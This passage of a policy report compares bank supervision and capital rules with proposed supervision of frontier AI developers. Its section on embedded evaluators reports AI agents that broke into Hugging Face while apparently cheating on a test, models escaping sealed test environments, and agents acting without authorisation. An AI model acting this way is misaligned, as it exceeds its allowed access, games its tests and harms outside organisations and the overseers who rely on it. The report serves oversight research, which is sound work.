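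Examiners have also fallen behind the banks they supervise. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the number of OCC examiners grew by about 27%. The country has far fewer banks than it did, but the largest now trade complicated financial contracts that are much harder to assess than a loan file.

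The career incentives of examiners make this worse, even under leaders who want strict supervision. When senior officials notice a danger across the industry, such as rapid growth in one kind of lending, they add it to a list of priorities. Examiners who work through the list have done what their superiors asked, but an examiner who neglects it to pursue an odd feature of one bank risks a reprimand to prevent a failure that will probably never happen. The list helps examiners address known dangers but discourages them from looking for new ones. It also annoys banks, because examiners may issue trivial findings to show that they have covered every item. Tarullo's explanation would account for both the industry's complaints and the failure at SVB, though he supports it mainly with case studies and conversations with supervisors, not with a statistical test.

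Congress tried to protect supervisors from short-term politics by letting the agencies fund themselves and by limiting the president's power to dismiss some of their leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down such limits for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC but perhaps not to the Federal Reserve, which the Court treated as a special case in another decision that day. Officials the president can dismiss at will have more reason to favour lending and growth before the next election. Tarullo thinks that modest reforms would help only a little and that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best way to improve examiners' work.

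### The narrowing of supervision in 2025 and 2026

The agencies' current leaders drew a different lesson from 2023. They argue that examiners paid too much attention to paperwork and should concentrate on "material financial risk", meaning threats that could seriously damage a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, set out this policy in June 2025, and that autumn the Federal Reserve said it would cut its supervisory staff by 30%. In November 2025 it changed its ratings so that a large company can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient. SVB's parent lost its well-managed status in August 2022 because of that deficiency, which would not be enough on its own under the new system. Since April 2026 Federal Reserve examiners have also needed specific approval for each horizontal review.

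The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC on 27 August. Congress had let the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices without defining the phrase. Some courts used a description that John Horne, then the chief federal supervisor of thrifts, gave Congress in 1966. He included any imprudent practice whose "possible consequences" were abnormal risk, loss or damage. Under the new rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it meets both of these conditions:

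- it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation;
- it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

The change from "possible" to "likely" matters most. Examiners can issue an MRA on slightly weaker grounds, when they could reasonably expect material harm under current or foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for a substantive breach of banking law.

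Suppose a bank lets the same employee approve payments and record them, and nobody has stolen anything. An examiner who can't show that a material loss is reasonably foreseeable may now make only a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to its directors, and examiners aren't allowed to track whether the bank responds. Even if the bank ignores the observation for years, examiners can't turn it into a matter requiring attention (MRA) unless the bank or its circumstances change, though they can take the weakness into account in the bank's rating.

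Supporters say examiners had been making policy in private. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that MRAs are formally non-binding but often work as mandates, and that examiners had extended their discretion to matters with little bearing on a bank's health. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs, which it thinks will save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year on consultants, staff time and technology. SVB gives this side some support, since its examiners wrote many findings about process but missed the risk in its bonds. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes overreach but calls the new focus "badly misguided", because weak processes can undo the protection capital rules are supposed to provide.

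Several of the 36 public comments made a related objection, that examiners who must wait until serious harm is likely may be too late to prevent it, and may never be able to act on an improbable but catastrophic danger. Critics also said that poor policies and controls give early warning of losses. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still act when a weak control threatened material harm, for example when criminals could exploit outdated computer systems.

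Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51%. The agencies refused to set a figure because it would give a false sense of precision, and they left the decision to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning".

The agencies say the new standard could have caught SVB's problem, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable in 2022 and SVB's exposure to it could have justified an MRA. That is a fair reading of the rule, and a greater focus on financial risk might have led examiners to look at the bonds sooner. But SVB already had many findings against it, and its supervisors did not force it to respond. The rule does little to fix that. The agencies state that a bank's failure to fix an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so to issue an order for such a practice they would still have to show that material harm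 was likely. The May 2022 findings about SVB's directors and risk managers would also have needed a clear link to financial losses.

The definition of harm is also narrow in that it covers only damage to the bank's own capital, assets, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, and losses to the insurance fund. The agencies treat danger to the wider financial system separately, although one commenter pointed out that a large bank could cause or spread a problem without suffering much itself. An AI authority could not adopt this standard unchanged, because a developer could remain profitable while its model did serious damage to other people.

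The agencies dropped the part of their proposal that would have applied the definition to individual bankers. Under it, a banker could have lent recklessly at a bank too large for the loans to threaten its finances, then moved to a smaller bank and done the same. Older, broader standards still apply to individuals.

The rule took effect on 2 November 2026. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC also revised its enforcement manual and published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, so outsiders can now read the instructions, though the findings remain secret. A May 2026 proposal to tie CAMELS ratings more closely to financial condition was still pending when the agencies issued the rule. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*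 (2026), it has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Future Federal Reserve leaders could withdraw that guidance fairly easily, while the OCC and the FDIC would normally have to publish a new proposal and take comments before changing their rule.

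## Putting examiners inside AI developers

Congress gave bank examiners the right to read a bank's private records. No federal law gives officials a similar continuing right at an AI developer. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that federal law should. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access by contract, which gives a first idea of what an examiner might see.

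### Wills's case for supervision

Wills takes his definition of supervision from banking. Officials could read a developer's internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings without first suspecting the company of anything. They could respond with measures ranging from informal advice to delaying a product.

He doesn't recommend this for every industry. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says governments should use supervision only when three conditions hold:

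- no other kind of regulation can achieve the government's aim;
- the aim matters enough to justify the risk of giving officials discretion;
- supervision could achieve it.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. He argues that fixed rules would soon go out of date and that lawsuits deal poorly with harms to society as a whole, such as help with building weapons. The companies also know far more than the government, and supervisors would learn as they worked.

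The first condition is harder to meet than he suggests. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would also judge each developer's plan individually, and an agency that licensed each release could update its tests. But neither would show officials what a company does with models it hasn't released. Supervisors could learn of abilities a company had not announced and watch how it used its own AI tools. The case for supervision over cheaper methods depends on how much of the danger arises inside the company, before release.

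On the second condition, Wills concedes that the most serious risks are still speculative. He treats this as a reason to start with supervision, because officials could watch for danger and build expertise without imposing strict rules too early. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can reply that the drawbacks of discretion will come sooner and more surely than the benefits. Wills himself acknowledges that discretion may lead officials to make arbitrary decisions or block useful products, and may leave companies unsure how to comply.

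A law could limit these drawbacks by restricting the most drastic powers. Supervisors might be free to ask questions and give advice, but have to give written reasons for any order to stop a model and defend it quickly in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes prompt court review of emergency orders. Such a rule would have helped Anthropic when the administration put export controls on two of the company's models without a clear public standard.

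The evidence from banking gives the third condition some support, since banks that got more attention from supervisors took less risk. But those supervisors had long experience recognizing bad loans, and nobody has comparable experience recognizing dangerous AI models.

Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information. At first the supervisors might mostly pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also slow the spread of a new capability so that important institutions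 had time to adapt. A power company, for example, could repair its software before everyone had a model that could find the flaws in it.

This permission would be a licence, not a charter. The computing threshold would have the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, so their research-spending test would fit better.

### Continuous attention to each company

A supervisor could have all these powers and still visit only once a year, but the largest American banks get much closer attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people, each dedicated to one of the eight largest banking groups. Large banks send supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. In meetings, team members sometimes ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. A team that stays with one company learns its systems and habits, and both sides have a reason to cooperate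 because they will meet again.

Resident inspectors supervise nuclear power plants in a similar way. This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI has few companies to watch, as Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American developers. Its failures would do great damage if the harms people fear are realistic.

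Continuous supervision is also harder to game, because a company that knows the date and questions of its next inspection can prepare for those and neglect everything else. AI changes too quickly for yearly examinations. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, so they would have been less frequent than the company's updates to its own assessment.

Finance and nuclear power have agreed measures of danger that AI lacks. Banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad trading day, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. The lack of a measure could strengthen the case for supervision, because an official can use judgement where a rule would need a number, but it also makes it harder for the official to convince a reluctant company, or a court, that a danger is serious. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated even though they could look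 up the market price of its bonds.

Some monitoring could be automatic. FINRA's computers search records of securities trades for signs of manipulation, which works because brokers report trades in a standard form. A developer could similarly send a supervisor the alerts from its internal monitoring software, or records of how much computing power each project uses. This would help the supervisor find known kinds of problems sooner, but it would still need people to look for new ones.

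Supervisors of large banks mostly assess how well a bank manages its risks and investigate particular risks more selectively. An AI examiner could start the same way, by asking who has the authority to stop a training run and whether anyone has ever used it. To avoid the mistake made at Silicon Valley Bank, the examiner would also have to choose some of the company's safety tests and repeat them.

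### What an examiner would read

| In a bank | At an AI developer | What the examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Loan files | Logs of what models did, including the reasoning they wrote out as they worked | Whether the models behave as the company reports |
| Stress tests | Results and methods of capability evaluations | Whether testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Records of fraud and losses | Incident records, including near misses | Whether the same fault keeps returning |
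| Reviews of computer security | Controls on access to model weights and on test environments | Whether a thief, an employee or a model could get round them |
| Business plans | Plans for using models inside the company | What an unreleased model is allowed to do, and who watches it |

Suppose Calder AI, the fictional laboratory, says that software monitors every AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) working inside the company. An examiner compares the list of monitored agents with the records of computing use and finds that one research team is running 200 unmonitored agents, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

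Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about testing a model just before release, which is when outsiders usually saw it until recently. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. A model used inside the company can also cause harm long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Another weakness of pre-release tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

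People disagree about how much further an examiner's access should go. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in October that outside researchers should ideally see about as much of a developer's code as an employee would, including training code. Companies regard much of this code as their most valuable secret. An examiner checking whether training had rewarded a model for deceiving its testers would need the training records but might not need the details of the model's architecture.

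Giving officials secret information also gives hackers another target. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had got into its officials' emails, which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. An AI examiner could reduce the danger by studying model weights only on the developer's premises and never taking a copy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes other precautions, including sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and allowing only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

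### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which also commits them to use outside auditors or evaluators.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced its first full arrangement for embedding outside evaluators. Six staff from the evaluator METR have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared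 the arrangement to the permanent inspectors at the largest banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four groups to assess it from the inside.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
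| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results about unreleased models |
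| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't "employee-like". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

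The limits on talking to staff may matter most, because employees can tell an evaluator what to look for. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

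In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak. Federal law protects bank employees who report violations to a banking agency, and an AI supervisor would need similar protection for its sources.

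The evaluators have more freedom to publish than bank examiners, whose reports stay secret. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's consent. Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Transluce, however, can't publish results about unreleased models, including the kind involved in the Hugging Face breach. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

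The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it is assessing has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

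ARI would take at least part of this choice away from the companies. Government officials would do the main examinations and assign accredited private verifiers to each developer, and developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research. State law so far requires less. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but it doesn't require outside audits or give state officials a right to inspect.

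### What an examiner could have known before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the order of events supports its argument.

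An examiner with a bank examiner's access could have learned beforehand from the company's plans that it was going to test agents on cyberattacks. The examiner could also have asked how the test systems were separated from the internet, brought in specialists to try to break out of them, and checked who was watching the agents and could stop them.

Earlier incidents might also have warned an examiner. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on this claim, and the figure doesn't show how many of the incidents came before July. If several did, an examiner reading the incident records could have noticed that agents kept doing things their operators had not authorised.

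The examiner almost certainly could not have predicted that the agents would cooperate to attack a real company. Even afterwards, specialists struggled to work out what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and another non-profit had six days on site and so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work often contained errors or left out key details, and that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers themselves made these admissions.

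So the examiner could have warned OpenAI about a weak barrier without foreseeing the attack, just as a bank examiner can criticise a faulty lock without predicting a burglary. But the warning would have had to come at the right time. Suppose an examiner confirms in March that Calder's test computers have no route to the internet, and in May an engineer opens a route to download software. An examiner who visited only once a year would miss the change. Calder would have to report any such change to the supervisor, or the supervisor would need an automatic alert.

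The examiner would also need the power to make the company act, since Silicon Valley Bank failed while many of its examiners' findings were still unresolved. For a dangerous test, the simplest remedy is to let the examiner suspend it until the company has fixed the faulty safeguard. Officials would be more willing to order a pause of a few days than to revoke a licence.

A supervisor could have compared companies as well. Anthropic's models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. An agency that discovered the weakness at one company could have checked the others at once. METR works with both companies, but its confidentiality rules could prevent its researchers at one from using what their colleagues had learned at the other. A public agency would need legal authority to use findings from one company at another, as bank agencies do in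 their horizontal reviews.

### Pay and capture

Six people are a small team for a company the size of Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A government team could be larger. Placing 20 examiners at each of five developers would cost $50 million a year if each examiner cost $500,000. That is less than 1% of the combined research spending of five companies that each spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The companies could pay for the examiners through fees, as banks do.

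Hiring examiners would be harder than funding them. Developers can pay specialists far more than most government jobs do. Congress already lets the bank agencies set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale, and it could do the same for AI examiners. Wills adds that government can offer people a public purpose and the authority to make decisions.

Some skilled people do choose to work outside the companies. METR used non-public material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. But METR already has staff working on both companies, and a new federal agency would at first have to recruit from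 the same few groups.

Examiners who know a company well may also start to see things its way, or hope to work there later. METR depends on donations, but it also needs companies' permission to see their systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships influenced which redactions METR challenged, and that METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions. An official with a legal right to enter would not need the company's goodwill to get in, but would still rely on its staff to find and explain documents.

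Bank regulators can limit capture by moving examiners to a different bank at least every five years, having colleagues review their work, and making them wait before taking a job at a bank they supervised. These rules would need changing for AI. Developers can release several generations of models in five years, so examiners might have to move every two years, which would give them less time to get to know each company. Bank examiners who are temporarily banned from working for a bank they supervised still have thousands of others to choose from. But an AI examiner who had rotated through all five leading developers would be barred from most of the best-paid jobs in the field until the ban ended, so some candidates would turn down the post.

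## Bank capital requirements and how they are calculated

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could choose when to act, and they hesitated. Capital requirements give supervisors less discretion, because the law obliges them to restrict a bank, and eventually close it, as its capital falls.

### What counts as capital

Regulators start with a bank's equity, which is its assets minus its liabilities. They then subtract items that would be worth little if the bank failed, such as goodwill, the premium it paid when it bought another company. The strictest measure, common equity tier 1, consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 capital also includes preferred shares with no repayment date. Total capital adds a limited amount of the bank's allowance for loan losses and some long-term debt, whose holders get paid only after depositors and most other creditors.

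People often confuse capital with reserves, which are the cash in a bank's vaults and the money in its account at the Federal Reserve. If a bank sells $1 billion of new shares and lends it all to businesses, its capital rises by $1 billion and its reserves end up unchanged. If customers deposit $1 billion in cash, its reserves rise by $1 billion and its capital stays the same. A requirement to "hold" more capital therefore limits how much of its lending a bank can fund with borrowed money. The Federal Reserve cut its reserve requirement to zero in March 2020, but the capital requirements stayed in force.

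Besides absorbing losses, capital gives owners something to lose. In the earlier example, owners with $10 million of capital wanted to take a bet that was equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. Owners with $30 million would bear the whole loss, so the bet would cost them $5 million on average. Any capital above $20 million would deter them.

### Risk weights and two ratios

Regulators multiply the value of each of a bank's assets by a weight before adding them up, because some assets, such as a loan to a restaurant, are more likely to default than others, such as Treasury bonds. *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), the main US proposal to change the weights, issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, gives the current figures as 100% for business loans and 50% for eligible first mortgages. Treasury bonds have a weight of zero. A mortgage is eligible if, among other things,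 the lender made it prudently and the borrower is less than 90 days behind on payments.

Take a bank with $100 billion of assets and $6.5 billion of capital, all of it common equity.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | $20 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Eligible first mortgages | $30 billion | 50% | $15 billion |
| Business loans | $50 billion | 100% | $50 billion |
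| Total | $100 billion | | $65 billion |

The bank's risk-based capital ratio is $6.5 billion divided by $65 billion, or 10%. Its leverage ratio, which uses unweighted total assets, is 6.5%. At the 8% minimum for total capital, each $100 of business loans requires $8 of capital, each $100 of mortgages requires $4, and Treasury bonds require none.

If the bank writes off $3 billion of business loans, or 3% of its assets, its owners' equity falls by nearly half, to $3.5 billion. Its risk-weighted assets fall to $62 billion and its total assets to $97 billion. The risk-based ratio drops to about 5.6% and the leverage ratio to about 3.6%.

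### Prompt corrective action, level by level

In the 1980s supervisors let many insolvent thrifts stay open, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties supervisors' duties to a bank's capital ratios. eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the online edition of the OCC's rule, lists the levels for national banks. The FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) uses the same cut-offs for the two lowest categories. A bank needs to pass every capital test to stay in either of the top two categories.

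| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Loss that puts the example bank here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Anything up to about $1.4 billion |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | More than about $1.4 billion |
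| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | More than about $2.8 billion |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Not used | Tangible equity (roughly, tier 1 capital plus other perpetual preferred shares) of 2% of assets or less | About $4.6 billion or more |

The $3 billion loss makes the example bank significantly undercapitalised, because its total capital ratio of 5.6% is below 6%. It would do better on the other measures, and its common equity would still count as adequate. If it also had $300 million of the long-term debt that counts towards total capital, that ratio would be 6.1% and the bank would be classed as undercapitalised instead.

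After a first small loss, the bank would no longer be "well capitalised" and would need the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, who move large sums between banks in search of the best interest rate. Once its losses passed $1.4 billion, it would have 45 days to send the OCC a plan for restoring its capital, and the OCC would normally have 60 days to answer. Until the bank recovered, the law would restrict its growth and require it to get approval for some kinds of expansion, such as buying another company. Any company that controlled the bank would have to guarantee the plan. If the bank failed to carry out the plan while its losses still stood at $3 billion, that company would owe about $1.5 billion, enough to make the bank adequately capitalised again.

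If losses reached $2.8 billion, the law would also restrict senior executives' pay. The OCC would have to impose at least one other measure from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, find a buyer or replace its directors. A bank with slightly higher ratios faces the same treatment if it doesn't submit an acceptable plan.

After losing $4.6 billion, the bank would have $1.9 billion of equity left. It would generally have to stop paying the holders of its long-term debt, and its regulator would have to appoint a receiver within 90 days unless the FDIC agreed that another course would work better. Congress deliberately required this while the bank was still solvent on paper, because the assets of a failing bank usually sell for less than their value in its accounts. If the regulator waited for the equity to reach zero, the deposit insurance fund would probably take a loss.

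If a bank is in unsafe condition, or has failed to fix a poor rating for its loans, management, earnings or liquidity, the OCC can treat it as if it were one category lower. But the OCC can't move a bank into the critical category this way, so only the ratio can trigger the 90-day deadline.

The system depends on timely accounts. Banks report their capital every quarter, and a bank that delays recognising loan losses will look healthier than it is. Between reports, a bank has 15 days to tell the OCC about an event that would lower its category. Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised in its last report before it collapsed. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after 2008, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after other problems have appeared. The office recommended adding other triggers.

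### Buffers and stress tests

Banks must also have a buffer of common equity above the minimums. The basic buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which brings the requirement for total capital to 10.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer isn't breaking the rules, but it faces limits on how much of its profit it can pay out. The example bank, at 10%, is well capitalised but half a percentage point short of the full buffer, so its dividends, share buybacks and certain executive bonuses would be limited to 60% of its recent profits. After a $1 billion loss, it could make none of these payments.

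For bank holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets, the Federal Reserve sets the buffer with a stress test. Its staff estimate each company's losses and income over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 companies tested would together have lost more than $550 billion, and their common equity would have fallen from 13.4% of risk-weighted assets to 11.6%. A company's buffer is the fall in its own ratio plus a year of its planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a company's ratio fell by 3.2 points and its dividends were worth 0.4 points, it would need a buffer of 3.6%.

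The largest banking groups must also meet a surcharge that rises with their importance to the financial system. Bowman (2026) told the Senate in February that the Federal Reserve Board was considering changes to all four parts of its capital rules for large banks: the stress tests, the surcharge, the international Basel III standards, and the supplementary leverage ratio, which also counts promises to lend and other commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet.

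On 30 September 2026 the Board voted 6–1 to average each company's stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment every year on its models and scenarios (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging will make requirements steadier, but it will also delay the response to a company that has suddenly become riskier. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also lets banks see which assets the models treat too leniently and buy more of those.

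### Whether capital prevents failure

A capital ratio can be a useful trigger for supervisors to act because banks usually show signs of trouble before they fail. *Failing Banks* (2024), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, covers about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Before a typical failure, losses mounted, the bank became less solvent, and it relied more on expensive borrowing in place of ordinary deposits. Simple figures from published accounts predicted failure well. Even before deposit insurance, when runs were common, the banks that failed after a run were usually weak already.

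This is good evidence for acting when capital falls, but it doesn't show that a higher requirement would have saved those banks, because bad loans both use up capital and cause failure. *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance during Financial Crises?* (Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman, 2013) addresses the question more directly by looking at how much capital American banks had before trouble began. Between 1984 and 2010, small banks with more capital were more likely to survive both in normal times and in crises, while for medium and large banks the advantage appeared mainly in banking crises. Part of the advantage may come from cautious managers, who choose both more capital and safer loans.

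The results are less encouraging for whole countries. *Bank Capital Redux* (2017), by Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, used data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis, and rapid growth in lending was a better predictor of one. But countries with better-capitalised banks recovered much faster after a crisis. Capital may appear unrelated to the likelihood of a crisis partly because investors and regulators demand more of it when banks take more risk, which would hide any protection it gives. A national average can also conceal a few very weak banks.

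### How much is enough

The minimum and the basic buffer together require $6.8 billion of total capital from the example bank. Most researchers who have estimated the best level put it higher. Economists at the International Monetary Fund led by Jihad Dagher estimated in 2016 that capital of 15% to 23% of risk-weighted assets, or $9.8 billion to $15 billion for this bank, would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in advanced economies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis proposed 23.5% for large banks, or $15.3 billion. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), want 20% to 30% of total assets, without risk weights, which would be $20 billion to $30 billion.

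The main disagreement is about how much capital costs banks. Bankers say shareholders demand a higher return than depositors, so a bank that needs more equity will charge more for loans or make fewer. Admati and Hellwig reply that shareholders demand a high return partly because banks borrow so much. If a bank borrowed less, its shares would be safer and investors would accept a lower return. Banks would still pay more tax, because they can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profit, and the extra tax would benefit taxpayers.

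The estimated effect on borrowers is modest. In 2010 the Basel Committee, the group of national regulators that agrees international bank rules, estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by 0.13 percentage points, or about $1,300 a year on a $1 million loan. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on how often crises happen and how much damage they do, and researchers have few crises to study. The IMF economists also found that the benefit of adding capital shrinks as capital rises, since beyond about 23%, more capital would help only in the rarest and worst crises.

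A stronger argument against high requirements is that they can push lending out of banks. The Federal Reserve (2026) said its March proposals would give banks less reason to leave mortgages and business loans to lenders outside the regulated banking sector. If a requirement only moves risky loans to companies that no one examines, it makes banks safer but helps the economy less.

### Moving assets to lower the weights

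A bank can raise its risk-based ratio without raising any capital. If the example bank sold $10 billion of business loans and bought Treasury bonds, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $55 billion and its ratio would rise from 10% to 11.8%. Regulators want this effect because the bank would lose less in a wave of defaults, but it becomes a problem when a bank's risk-weighted assets fall by more than its actual risk.

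Treasury bonds, for example, have a zero weight that reflects only the risk of default. If the example bank's bonds had an average duration of five years and interest rates rose by three percentage points, the bonds would lose about $3 billion, as much as the bad business loans did. But the bank's reported ratio might not change, because most banks outside the largest groups leave such losses out of their regulatory capital, as Silicon Valley Bank did. European regulators also gave Greek government bonds a zero weight, but in 2012 private holders had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value.

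Banks can also lower their capital requirements through the way they structure a deal. Before 2008, banks moved $1.3 trillion of assets into separate vehicles that borrowed from investors for short periods. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), found that the banks guaranteed the investors against most losses but structured the guarantees so that they had to hold far less capital. When the assets lost value, the banks bore most of the losses.

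The largest banks have also been able to use their own models to calculate risk weights. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, these banks now calculate their ratios twice, once with standard weights and once with internal models, and the stricter result applies. This limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and understated it more when they stood to gain more.

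The leverage ratio limits all these methods because a bank can't improve it by swapping one asset for another. But it can also encourage a bank to hold riskier assets. A bank with $80 billion of Treasury bonds and $20 billion of business loans needs only $1.6 billion of capital under the 8% risk-based minimum, but $4 billion under a 4% leverage minimum. It could swap $30 billion of its bonds for business loans without needing more capital. Regulators therefore use both ratios and try to set the leverage minimum low enough that the risk-based requirement is usually higher.

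The agencies eased the leverage rule for the largest groups in late 2025, partly to encourage those groups to trade more Treasury bonds. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that the banks within these groups now face an add-on of at most 1%, for a total of at most 4%, down from 6%.

### The proposals of 2026

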